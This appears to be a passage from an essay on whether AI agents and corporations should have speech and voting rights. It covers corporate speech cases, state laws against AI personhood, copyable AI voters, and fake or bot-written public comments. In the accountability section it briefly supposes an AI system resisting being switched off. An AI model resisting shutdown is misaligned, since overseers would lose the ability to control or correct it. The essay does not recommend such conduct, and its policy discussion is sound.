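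Much of this would be just as wrong if humans did it. A marketing agency could invent the same fake people, and a law against impersonation would apply to both. Siebecker's distinctive point is that nobody at Fun Guns holds, or even chose, the opinions that Ethel spreads. If AI systems increasingly decide what companies say, he argues, giving companies the same political rights as humans "surrenders the political realm to algorithmic entities". He concludes that the law should at least curtail those rights.

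His evidence that software already governs companies is weaker. The usual example of an AI board member is VITAL, an investment algorithm that a Hong Kong venture capital firm appointed to its board in 2014. Anschuetz notes in *How a DU Expert Is Tackling AI and Corporate Power* that the appointment may have been a publicity stunt. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, requires every corporate director to be a natural person. Companies rely on AI agents far more now than in 2022, so a board could easily approve an agent's political plan without much thought, but human directors would still have approved it.

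That makes the problem a matter of degree, and Siebecker's later work suits it better. *Democracy, Discourse, and the Artificially Intelligent Corporation*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes his proposal to reinterpret managers' duties to the company. Managers would have to keep consulting shareholders and other affected groups, and could use AI to find out what those people want. A company that did this before campaigning would have a better claim to speak for its members than most companies do today.

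In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, a paper for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett (2026) is more worried about where the corporate analogy leads. A company could argue that whatever its AI system writes is the company's own speech. Courts would then protect the output because of who owns the system, without deciding whether the system is a person. Ehrett calls this perhaps the cleanest path to AI personhood in practice. He expects it to make companies harder to sue and to let the few firms with the most computing power flood public debate with constitutionally protected speech.

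The other argument Ehrett considers is an analogy with animals. In the 2010s lawyers asked New York courts to free two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, by recognising them as legal persons. They pointed to the animals' self-awareness, planning and social rules, all of which a current AI model can at least appear to have. An appeals court refused because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. Ehrett thinks the same reasoning excludes AI systems.

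This test explains quite well why companies count as persons and chimpanzees don't, since a company can pay a fine and a court can order its directors to act. The test may not exclude software permanently, though, because a legislature could require AI agents to hold money for fines. An agent with that money would meet part of the test that Tommy the chimpanzee failed, without having a better claim than he did to anyone's concern.

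An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, argues that the corporate cases do not apply to agents. It says those cases rest on the unstated premise that a company expresses the views of identifiable people, such as shareholders, directors and officers. Justice Amy Coney Barrett came close to stating that premise in *Moody v. NetChoice* when she wrote that corporations have First Amendment rights and are "composed of human beings" who have them too. The essay argues that a swarm of autonomous agents does not express anyone's views in this way.

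The essay proposes a threshold test borrowed from the US Copyright Office, which won't register machine-made works without enough human authorship. A court would ask how much a person contributed to the message and how predictably the message followed from that contribution. A journalist who uses AI to tighten an article she wrote would pass, but a campaign worker who gives a swarm of agents a general goal and lets them write thousands of messages would fail.

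The machinist would probably fail as well, because he gave a general instruction and could not have predicted the comment. A trade association's comment would pass because a human employee wrote it, even though its members never saw it. The essay offers a safe harbour to people who can produce drafts or chat logs showing a meaningful contribution. The machinist could qualify by editing the draft, but he would have to keep records to prove that he is speaking, which people who write with a pen don't have to do.

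### The case for protecting speech whoever produces it

People who want to extend corporate speech rights to agents have a serious answer to these arguments. The Knight essay's premise about identifiable people is one interpretation of the cases, and Powell's opinion in *Bellotti* supports the opposite view. He declined to decide which entities have rights and considered the speech instead. He wrote that the legislature may not dictate "the speakers who may address a public issue", and it would be odd to read that as covering only speakers with shareholders.

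The association rationale was always partly a fiction. Both *Bellotti* and *Citizens United* rejected laws defended as protecting dissenting shareholders, so the Court has protected corporate speech that many of a company's members oppose. A multinational's campaign against a tax mostly expresses its executives' judgement about profits. If the law protects such speech, critics of software seem to be holding it to a standard of sincerity that the law has never applied to corporations.

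Kennedy's main concern was that officials who may choose among speakers can use that power to choose among opinions. For example, a state whose governor is tired of criticism could ban "autonomous" political posts and let an election board decide which posts contain enough human input. A tenants' group that used an agent to write about evictions would then have to defend its working methods before a board the governor appointed, while the governor's supporters would probably have less trouble. This danger exists even if agents have no rights.

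The fact that users can always write for themselves is not a complete answer either. Stevens made a similar argument in *Citizens United*, noting that the owners of a small shop could place political advertisements in their own names. The majority replied that an alternative route doesn't excuse a ban, especially when the route is burdensome. Writing unaided is much more burdensome for the cleaner who reads English slowly than setting up a political committee is for a company.

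Stevens's best reply was that American law often distinguishes between speakers. It restricts the political activity of civil servants and soldiers and bars most foreigners from spending on elections. He observed that if a speaker's identity never mattered, the wartime broadcasts of "Tokyo Rose" to American troops would have deserved the same protection as speech by Allied commanders. A restriction on AI agents that nobody directs might be more like the rule on foreign money than like censorship, because it would limit participation by outsiders and leave every citizen free to make the same argument.

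The argument that a speaker's identity doesn't matter is stronger against bans on speech than as a basis for political standing. The Court could treat identity as unimportant partly because no one doubted that there was a speaker. Each of the corporate cases also involved somebody who could be held responsible. Massachusetts could threaten Gillette's officers with prison, and a company that lied in its advertisements could lose money in court.

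### Should companies vote?

Stevens wrote sarcastically that, on the majority's view, it might be a First Amendment problem that corporations can't vote, since voting is a form of speech. The legal scholar John Hasnas took a related question seriously in a 2018 article, *Should Corporations Have the Right to Vote?*, which starts from moral responsibility rather than free speech.

Many philosophers think that a company can itself be to blame for an oil spill, apart from any employee. Philip Pettit gave an influential defence of this view in 2007. He argued that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces morally significant choices, can judge which option is better and can act on that judgement, and that a well-organised company meets all three conditions.

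Pettit argues that a company makes its own judgements. Suppose three directors agree that their company should support an emissions rule only if the rule is both lawful and affordable.

| Director | Is it lawful? | Is it affordable? | Support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors think the rule is lawful, most think it is affordable, and most oppose it. A company that reported all three majorities as its own views would contradict itself. If it has to be consistent, it can follow the majorities on lawfulness and affordability and support the rule, even though Ben and Cleo oppose it. The company then holds a view that a vote on the rule itself would not have produced. This supports the idea that a company is an agent, but it makes it harder to say that the company merely speaks for its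 members.

Hasnas asks what follows if Pettit is right that companies can be morally responsible. The capacities that make a company responsible look very similar to those that distinguish adult voters from children, and companies live under laws they had no vote on. So it seems that a defender of corporate moral agency must either accept votes for companies or explain what else a voter needs. Hasnas calls this a paradox in his subtitle, and most readers will take it as a reason to doubt the theory rather than to give companies the vote.

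The same argument would apply to any AI agent that met Pettit's conditions. It is probably weaker than it looks in both cases, because responsibility is not normally enough for a vote. A French tourist who steals a car in Ohio is fully responsible for the theft but can't vote there. Voting also requires something like membership or a stake in the place, and today's agents fail those conditions. Another problem is that Gillette's American shareholders already vote, so a ballot for Gillette would give some of them a second say. An agent's ballot would do the same for its owner.

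A few places do give companies a part in elections. The City of London, the old financial district, has about 8,600 residents, while more than 600,000 people work there. Britain abolished business votes in other local elections in 1969, but the City kept its own and widened them in 2002. A firm with fewer than ten workers there appoints one voter. Larger firms appoint one for every five workers up to fifty, and one more for each further fifty, so a bank with 500 workers in the City appoints 19.

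A firm appoints human voters, who cast secret ballots, so it can't check how they vote. The arrangement is best understood as a rough way of representing commuters. It gives little support for letting artificial entities vote, and an employer couldn't use it to register 19 AI agents.

Fenwick Island, a small beach resort town in Delaware, lets companies and trusts that own property there vote in town elections through a human representative. Supporters say many owners hold their houses through a company and pay local taxes. In 2023 the council of Seaford, a Delaware town of about 8,000 people, approved a similar rule, but it stalled in the state legislature, which has to approve town charters.

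The best-known warning comes from Newark, Delaware, which let companies that owned property vote in a 2018 referendum on borrowing. The press later reported that one property manager had voted 31 times, once for each company he represented. This was apparently legal, because the law treated each company as a separate voter. Newark afterwards changed its rules.

Setting up a company takes money and paperwork, and in Newark each company also had to own property. Copying an agent takes seconds and requires none of these. Any rule that gave each agent a vote, or even counted each agent's opinion separately, would reproduce Newark's problem on a much larger scale unless it tied every agent to a person and counted each person only once.

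### Powers that a state can withhold

In 2026, legislators in Hawaii and the backers of a ballot initiative in Montana tried a new way around *Citizens United*, based on the state laws that create companies rather than on the First Amendment. Those laws usually give a company the same general powers as an individual. The proposals would remove election spending from those powers. A company would then have no power to buy a campaign advertisement, so there would be no speech for the state to restrict. The proposals also relied on the principle that a company from another state gets no greater powers than a local one.

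The idea predates the campaign. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1819 that a corporation has "only those properties which the charter of its creation confers upon it". In *Justice Rehnquist's Dissent in First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti*, Rehnquist (1978) built on this. He noted that the Court had first treated companies as "persons" under the Fourteenth Amendment without argument or discussion, and argued that a state may create companies for business without also giving them political liberties that the business doesn't require.

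Kennedy's answer, taken from an earlier dissent by Scalia, was that a state can't make companies give up First Amendment rights in exchange for advantages such as limited liability. Supporters of the new approach reply that withholding a power differs from making companies give up rights in exchange for one. It's doubtful that the present Court would accept this distinction, because a company would lose the ability to run the same advertisements either way. Legislators would also have to decide how to treat newspapers. And a state can't redefine the powers of national banks, which have federal charters and made up two of the five plaintiffs in *Bellotti*.

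The approach would be much easier to apply to agents, at least as entities in their own right, because no state has granted them any powers to take away. If a legislature created a legal form for agents, it could list the powers it wanted them to have, such as holding money to pay fines, and leave out political spending. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by denying AI systems any legal personality and barring them from owning property or serving as company directors. Ehrett thinks the bill takes the right direction but is too broad, since its definition of AI seems to cover almost any modern computing.

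Withholding powers from companies would also limit the agents they use. If Montana's companies couldn't spend on elections, a Montana trucking company couldn't do so through software, because a company can't give an agent a power it lacks itself. But this method wouldn't apply to the machinist or the cleaner, because no state chartered them. A limit on what they may say through an agent would have to satisfy the First Amendment directly.

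## The view that politics should be kept for human beings

People who want to keep politics for human beings needn't object to the machinist's agent, so long as he reads its draft and sends the comment himself. They object to an agent having its own claim to a vote, a seat or a place in the tally. Some hold this view for religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill against AI personhood, invokes the doctrine that God made only humans in his image, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The doctrine settles the question for people who share it, but a law also binds people who don't, and they can reasonably ask for other reasons.

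There are secular arguments from equality, reciprocity, accountability and independence. They don't stand or fall together, and some would fail if AI systems changed.

### Voters who can be copied

If a town of 100,000 human voters gives every AI agent one vote, *m* agents hold *m*/(100,000 + *m*) of the vote.

| Agents with a vote | Agents' share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
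| 100,000 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 67% |
| 900,000 | 90% |

If each copy of an agent had a vote, 100,000 copies would hold half the vote in a town with 100,000 human voters, but far fewer could decide an election. If the human voters split 52,000 to 48,000, then 4,001 copies voting for the losing side would reverse the result, although they would make up less than 4% of the electorate. If only 40% of the humans turned out and split in the same proportion, the margin would be 1,600 votes and 1,601 copies would be enough. To add as many human voters, a faction would have to persuade people, bring them to town or raise children to voting age.

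In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machine minds with moral status at least equal to ours. Such minds could multiply about as fast as people could build hardware for them. Once they formed an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them political control, including control over property law and welfare payments. An equal basic income would shrink as the machine population grew, until no human could live on it.

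In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hope that digital minds will flourish, and they don't want to shut them out of society. But they think that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

The argument from equality would also apply to humans if they could be copied. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans making exact duplicates of themselves, and expect that countries would then change their constitutions to stop the side that could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning. Equality is therefore a reason to worry about any voter who can be copied cheaply, which today means software, but it isn't a reason to prefer humans as such.

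Copying does less damage in a consultation, where the number of comments doesn't decide the outcome, but it can still crowd people out. Suppose a town planner has forty hours to read comments on a proposed warehouse and each takes her four minutes, so she can read 600. If 600 residents write, she reads every one. If the developer's agents add 5,400 comments, all in different words, and she picks 600 of the 6,000 at random, she will read about 60 from residents and leave about 540 of theirs unread.

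The number of public comments people can file through AI agents depends on how much money they have. If an agent can write and file a comment for ten cents, a resident with $5 to spare can file 50 and a developer with $50,000 can file 500,000. Cheaper agents don't close the gap, because at one cent a comment both can file ten times as many, and the developer can still file 10,000 for every one the resident files.

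Denying agents standing of their own wouldn't prevent this, because the developer could file the comments in the names of willing people. Consultations need rules about who may comment and how often. The problem in elections arises only if agents can vote.

### Ways of counting copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who made duplicates might have to share one vote with them. A resident who made 99 copies would have a hundredth of a vote, and so would each copy. The town would still have 100,000 votes, so nobody would have an electoral reason to make copies.

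The equivalent for AI agents would be one vote for each lineage, meaning all the copies that descend from one original. If twenty models qualified, they would have 20 votes out of 100,020. Bostrom and Shulman offer some support for treating copies as a unit. They suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, because the law already holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and such copies may resemble one another more than a person resembles their own self from decades earlier.

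It is hard to decide when a new lineage begins. A company can adjust a model slightly and give it another name. If the adjusted model gets its own vote, the company can still buy its 4,001 votes, at a higher price. If an adjusted or diverged model never gets its own vote, a copy that has spent ten years running a care home must share a vote with one that has spent them trading grain, even if their goals conflict. A waiting period before a copy can vote helps only a little, because patient owners can wait it out.

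A legislature could avoid the question by fixing the agents' total number of votes. Slovenia's parliament reserves one seat each for the country's Italian and Hungarian minorities, whatever their numbers. To have 1% of the vote in the town of 100,000, agents would get 1,010 votes, whether there were a thousand agents or a billion. This would prevent a takeover, but agents who voted together could still overturn any human majority of fewer than 1,010. Companies would also have an obvious reason to fight over a fixed block of votes.

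Human trustees avoid the problem of how to count AI votes, because a trustee can speak for an AI system's interests and still vote only once, as a citizen. Bostrom and Shulman expect existing AI systems to depend on advocates of this kind, as most animals do. They recommend that the largest AI organisations appoint someone to represent the interests of digital minds, and that the job become better funded and more independent over time. The trustee would need that independence, because someone the company can dismiss is in a weak position to tell it to stop.

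The remaining option is to limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom write that if pouring garden waste into a machine produced a baby every few minutes, societies would soon restrict reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or by issuing a fixed number of permits. They think similar rules for digital minds could be fair for the same reason. They would also let the law reduce the political power of illegally made copies, which removes the reason to make them.

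Limits would be very expensive if they applied to every agent an ordinary office runs. A commenter in the online discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* argued that giving a vote to each copy of an emulated person, or "em", would severely restrict legal copying. Anyone who wants agents to be cheap and plentiful therefore has a reason not to give them votes.

The copying argument shows that AI agents can't have votes on the same terms as humans. It doesn't rule out a fraction of a vote, a reserved seat or a trustee, so supporters of humans-only politics need another argument to exclude those.

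### Living under the laws

The argument from reciprocity rests mainly on the fact that citizens are bound by the laws they vote for. Someone who votes for a curfew, for example, has to be home by ten. People take more care over laws they will have to obey, and those who lose a vote can accept the result more easily because the winners must live with it too. An AI agent could vote for conscription without any risk of being called up, or vote to cut the ambulance service without ever needing an ambulance.

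Humans also vote on laws that will never affect them. An 80-year-old man votes on conscription and school budgets, and nobody thinks he should lose his vote on those issues. But he was once young enough to be conscripted, and other people's taxes paid for his schooling. His younger neighbours accept his vote on schools partly because they expect to vote on pensions when they are old. Reciprocity works over a whole life and across all laws together, so it would be a bad test if officials applied it to one law at a time.

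Today's agents have no whole life to apply it to. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure will often lead to older digital minds, even conscious ones, being erased so that the newest edition can run on the same hardware. An electorate of such minds would be replaced before it had to live with the budgets it passed.

Some laws would affect agents directly, such as a tax on computing or a rule about deleting them. If agents had interests, reciprocity would be a reason to hear them on those laws, but hardly a reason to hear them on laws about the ambulance service.

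### Punishment and removal

Voters don't have to answer for their votes, and the secret ballot exists so that nobody can punish them. The argument from accountability is therefore weaker against letting agents vote than against letting them donate, petition or, above all, hold office.

In 2024 Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot make the decisions. He lost heavily. If he had won, the voters could have removed him at the next election, and the chatbot with him. But elections also work by making officials worry about removal, and a chatbot that doesn't care whether it stays in office has no such reason to behave well. Developers try not to build systems that care a great deal about staying in place, because such a system might resist being switched off.

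Criminal law has the same problem. A mayor who takes a bribe may go to prison, but if an agent is shut down, its owner can start another copy, and any fine the agent pays is the owner's money. Bostrom and Shulman describe a harder case, in which a group of minds will sacrifice individual members for a common goal. Threatening one member doesn't deter the group, so penalties might have to target the goal itself or whoever made the minds.

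AI Frontiers gives the best reply. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a court could deter it by taking those away, whether or not it can feel fear. This might matter most when an agent causes harm on its own and nobody can prove that a particular human was negligent. On this view, legal personality would make agents more accountable.

Many legislators fear that companies will use AI agents to avoid liability. The sponsor of a bill in Oklahoma wanted to stop companies from pushing "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A company could give its agent a small bank account and a large job, then let the agent go bankrupt. Lawmakers could require a larger account or insurance, as they do for some companies. But even a well-designed scheme would only give a court something to take from the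 agent, not give the agent a reason to vote.

AI Frontiers also suggests that voting might align agents with human norms of civic duty, but that seems doubtful for agents like today's. People may learn from an election because they remember it and live among others who remember it too. A model normally learns from it only if its developer trains it on the experience, and the developer could do that without letting it vote.

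### The owner's second voice

The argument from independence has an ugly history. In the eighteenth century the jurist William Blackstone defended property qualifications for voting by arguing that the poorest men had no will of their own and would vote as others directed. Many of those men had firm opinions but lacked protection from landlords and employers. Parliament gave voters some protection in 1872 by making the ballot secret.

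A secret ballot can't protect an agent from its owner, who can show an identical copy the same ballot paper the night before the election and see how it votes. If the owner dislikes the answer, they can change the agent's instructions or retrain it. A landlord trying to control a tenant's vote also had to overcome the tenant's existing opinions, whereas a company can give an agent its opinions in the first place. If each agent gets a vote, a landowner who runs 500 of them may control 501 votes, including their own.

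Parents, schools and churches shape human opinions too, and Shulman and Bostrom add that a programmer can't build a mind without choosing some of its preferences. That is a fair reason not to condemn every maker who sets an agent's values, but it doesn't make the agent's vote independent. Children raised in the same house often disagree about politics, and their parents can't inspect their views before each election or reset them. There are also millions of parents, and only a few companies train the most capable models.

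Shulman and Bostrom suggest protecting humans in a mostly digital society by creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges. This might be very good for humans, but an election there would reveal little about what the digital minds would have thought if their makers hadn't chosen their loyalties. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that informed consent may not protect an AI's interests when somebody has engineered the consent.

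### An AI with a life of its own

All four arguments count against giving votes to today's agents. Suppose instead that an AI's life could go well or badly for it, and that it had stable values of its own that its maker could no longer change.

If an AI could be harmed, laws on property, working conditions and deletion could hurt it, and it would have to live under laws it had helped to make. The reciprocity argument for excluding it would then be much weaker. Accountability would become a practical problem rather than a reason for exclusion, because the AI would have something to lose. Courts would still need to know whether punishing one copy of the AI would matter to the other copies, and whether an AI with a backup would mind being deleted.

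Independence depends on how the AI came by its values. A company could train a million systems to oppose corporate taxes and then make the training impossible to undo. Their values would be stable, but the company would still have a million extra voices in an election. The argument still applies unless the AI has been able to examine and change its values, and outsiders have good evidence of this.

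The copying argument would be just as strong if AI agents could suffer, though harder to accept. A town wrongs nobody by refusing the vote to 100,000 copies of a filing program, but it might do a serious injustice if those copies could suffer under its laws. Counting them all equally would still give them half the vote. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans in such a case would resemble racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist.

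Beings with equal moral status can still be subject to different rules, since those that can easily copy themselves pose a problem that others don't. A rule for such beings is easier to defend if humans would accept it for themselves if they could also make copies. Having duplicates share one vote passes that test fairly well, but denying the vote to both originals and duplicates would not.

A permanent exclusion therefore needs a different foundation, one that makes being human matter in itself.

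### The Declaration of Independence

In a talk for Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI* (2026), the constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis argues that the Declaration of Independence grounds rights in human nature. People who already have rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness join as equals to form a government, which takes its just powers from their consent. On this account, freedom of speech protects conscious people who govern themselves by talking to one another. A language model can inform its readers, but it has no happiness to pursue and no intention behind its sentences, so Tsesis would give it neither free speech rights nor political rights.

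Tsesis also shares Salib's worry that protecting AI output would block regulation, including rules on labelling synthetic content and disclosing training data. Tsesis already regards American free speech law as too hostile to regulation and points to a federal ruling against a California law on deceptive election deepfakes.

Tsesis relies heavily on the abolitionists, who used the Declaration against slavery. At the same event, the historian Anne Twitty replied that the abolitionists were a small and widely hated minority. Defenders of slavery preferred to talk only about the Constitution. Abolitionists attacked most white Americans' assumptions about who deserved rights, so someone might follow their example by questioning the assumption that only humans speak.

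Twitty's strongest point was about the right to hear. In 1835 the American Anti-Slavery Society mailed large amounts of its literature to the South. Between 1836 and 1844 Congress set aside antislavery petitions without discussing them, and abolitionists objected that this violated the public's right to debate slavery as well as their own right to petition. Frederick Douglass said in 1860 that suppressing speech wrongs the hearer as well as the speaker. Scholars who want to protect AI output for its readers' sake could claim Douglass as a predecessor.

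Tsesis agreed that listeners have rights but put speakers at the centre of the First Amendment. Tsesis said the law sometimes restricts what listeners may learn. The owner of a listed drug company can't warn his mother to sell her shares before bad news comes out, however much she would like to know.

Even if Twitty is right about listeners, political standing requires more than a willing audience, and on that point Tsesis has the better case. But the Declaration permanently excludes machines only if its reference to "men" is what matters. Much of Tsesis's reasoning rests on consciousness and intention, and that reasoning wouldn't exclude an AI that had both. The founders never imagined such an AI, but that doesn't settle what their principles imply about it. Anthony Benezet, the Quaker whom Tsesis quotes on the equality of enslaved Africans, appealed to the human nature he shared with them.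 An AI couldn't appeal to a shared human nature, but it might be able to appeal to the capacities that made human nature matter to Benezet.

### State laws against AI personhood

AI Frontiers counted four American states that had barred legal personhood for AI systems by 1 September 2026: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Most state legislatures had finished meeting for the year by then.

In 2022, Idaho became the first state to deny AI legal personhood, for reasons that had little to do with chatbots. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) reports that Representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels with robot sex workers. The law, as reproduced in Justia's *Personhood Status* (2023), has two sentences. One denies personhood to environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects,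 and the other protects the status of existing towns and corporations.

North Dakota followed in 2023 with *House Bill No. 1361*, which excludes AI from the definition of "person" in the state's code. The Legislative Assembly dropped an earlier version that would also have denied AI "any right personhood entails". That phrase came closer to addressing political rights than anything the state enacted.

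Utah's law is broader. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water or atmospheric gases, and defined legal personhood to include obligations as well as rights. Utah's courts therefore can't make an agent itself liable for a fine, although supporters of limited personhood want this for the sake of accountability. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, sued in 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

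In April 2026, Tennessee enacted a law that excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to a summary by the legislative tracker FastDemocracy (2025).

None of the four laws mentions voting, petitions, public comments or campaign money, but the Tennessee House Republicans' publicity piece *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites attempts to run AI systems for office in Wyoming and abroad as a reason for that state's bill. The laws may still affect politics indirectly. If a North Dakota or Tennessee statute lets a "person" make a campaign contribution, it would not normally cover an agent giving on its own account. But agents had no recognised right to give before these laws, and AI Frontiers thinks the main effect of all four is to stop judges from recognising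 AI personhood on their own initiative.

Other bills go further. Missouri's *HB 1769* would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes of state law and bar them from marriage. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. The Regulatory Review found that none of these laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing the science. It cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the odds of AI having some kind of inner experience within ten years at between 25% and 30%. It proposes that the bans expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or that a review be compulsory if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

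The arguments from reciprocity, accountability and independence rest largely on what agents are like now, so it makes sense for a law based on them to have a review date. The copying argument will still hold as agents change, but it supports a narrower law. AI Frontiers, for example, suggests banning only AI voting. That would stop one company from creating thousands of voters, and lawmakers wouldn't have to decide whether an agent can owe a fine or feel anything.

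A ban on AI voting wouldn't change consultations, and the four existing laws don't either. If the cleaner lived in Nashville, Tennessee's definition of a person wouldn't stop her agent from filing a comment with the Labor Department in her name, because the comment would be hers and federal law would govern it.

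## What automated comments have done to public consultations

Software was causing problems in public consultations years before anyone could buy an AI agent. News reports tend to call any suspicious comment AI-generated, which confuses three different things. A comment is automated if software sends it, AI-written if a language model composed it, and falsely attributed if the person it names never agreed to it. Each can happen without the others. A union can use software to file 10,000 identical letters with every member's consent, a machinist can have a chatbot write a letter that he then reads and posts himself, and a forger can sign comments by hand with names copied from a phone book.

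### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms in the United States, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The commission received about 22 million comments on the proposal.

The Pew Research Center, in *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality Contain Many Inaccuracies and Duplicates* (2017), found that only about 6% of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. This proves automation but not wrongdoing, because advocacy groups on both sides had given supporters a text to sign, and the commission let organisers upload comments in bulk.

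Other comments had been disguised. The data scientist Jeff Kao reported in *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017) that about 1.3 million pro-repeal comments came from one template. Software that used no AI had assembled each one from interchangeable phrases, much as a mail merge does, so that no two looked quite alike. Kao also estimated that more than 99% of the comments people had actually written individually favored keeping the rules.

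The New York Attorney General's office took about four years to work out who had sent what. Its report, *Fake Comments* (2021), concluded that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, submitted under invented identities or under real people's names without permission. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had spent $4.2 million, or about fifty cents a comment, to produce more than 8.5 million of them. It hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but most of those firms made up the sign-ups. The office did not find that the broadband companies knew about the fabrication. Three of the marketing firms paid more than $4 million in penalties.

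People who wanted to keep the rules also filed fake comments. A 19-year-old college student filed 7.7 million using software and a website that generates false names. Someone investigators never identified filed about 1.6 million more.

The commission repealed the rules in December 2017 by three votes to two. The commission said in its order that it had not relied on comments without substance, which is believable because the three commissioners in the majority had wanted the repeal from the start. The false comments probably did the most harm by giving opponents an excuse to dismiss the hundreds of thousands of comments that people had written themselves.

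### A test with machine-written comments

The forgeries in the net neutrality docket were detectable partly because their text was repetitive. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested what would happen if the text varied. Idaho had asked the federal government for a waiver from the usual rules of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model, on comments from previous waiver consultations, and a bot then submitted 1,001 of the model's comments about Idaho's application.

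*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (Weiss, 2019) describes a test in which machine-written comments made up more than half of the 1,810 that a federal website received in one consultation. People asked to tell them from human comments were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Weiss then told the agency, which removed the test comments, so the experiment could not show whether they would have changed the decision. It did show that officials could no longer rely on repetition to find a fake campaign, even though the model Weiss used was far less capable than models that run on phones today.

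### Gas heaters in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to move homes from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that manufacturers would have had to aim for 30% of sales to be electric by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and to pay a fee of $50 to $500 on each gas appliance. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives.

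The proposed rule drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, while an item on the board's agenda usually draws a handful of comments. One email thanked the agency's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing the rule, which his own staff had written. Several came from a single address but carried different people's names. Staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they had sent or authorised the message. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about it.

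The Los Angeles Times found through public records requests that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". GovTech republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and had already taken credit in a sponsored trade magazine article, saying the emails made "a massive difference in turning the tide". He did not tell the Times who had paid. Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

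CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it sells AI tools for personalising messages. He says its staff approached more than half a million people on a list of advocates. If so, about one in twenty-five sent an email, which is possible for people who had signed up to be asked. The district told Planning Magazine, for *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, that language patterns and metadata had made the emails look suspect, but it never concluded that AI wrote them. A single sending address proves little, because a platform that forwards messages for willing residents would also send them from one address.

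The evidence for automation is good, and the evidence for AI writing is thin. The evidence that people's names were used without permission is serious, but it comes from only five replies. If those five people were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15% to about 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone who finds a stranger's opinion filed under her name has more reason to answer than someone who clicked a button and forgot about it, though plenty of people ignore any unexpected email from a government agency.

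Public Comment Search's database, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, lets residents search for comments filed under their names. Groups that supported the rules built it, and they say most of the comments in it came in bulk from two firms, CiviClick and Swing Strategies.

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, but many of the people who say this most loudly have an interest in saying it. Klink sells campaigns like this one, and the environmental groups want the board to reconsider. The board also faced a lot of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups against the rules, and Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, had warned the board that he would challenge any ban or penalty on gas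 appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting to speak for or against the rules, and Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) says they all seemed to be real people. Two members voting the other way would have reversed the result, and it is quite possible that 20,000 emails changed two members' votes, but nobody has shown that they did.

The board sent the rules back to a committee without a timetable. In March 2026 a group of 22 California officials asked the state attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura reported in mid-March that no formal investigation had begun.

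Similar complaints have come up elsewhere. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the emails opposing Bay Area air rules that carried their names. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered constituents' emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. CiviClick had also worked on the pipeline campaign.

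### An income tax in Washington State

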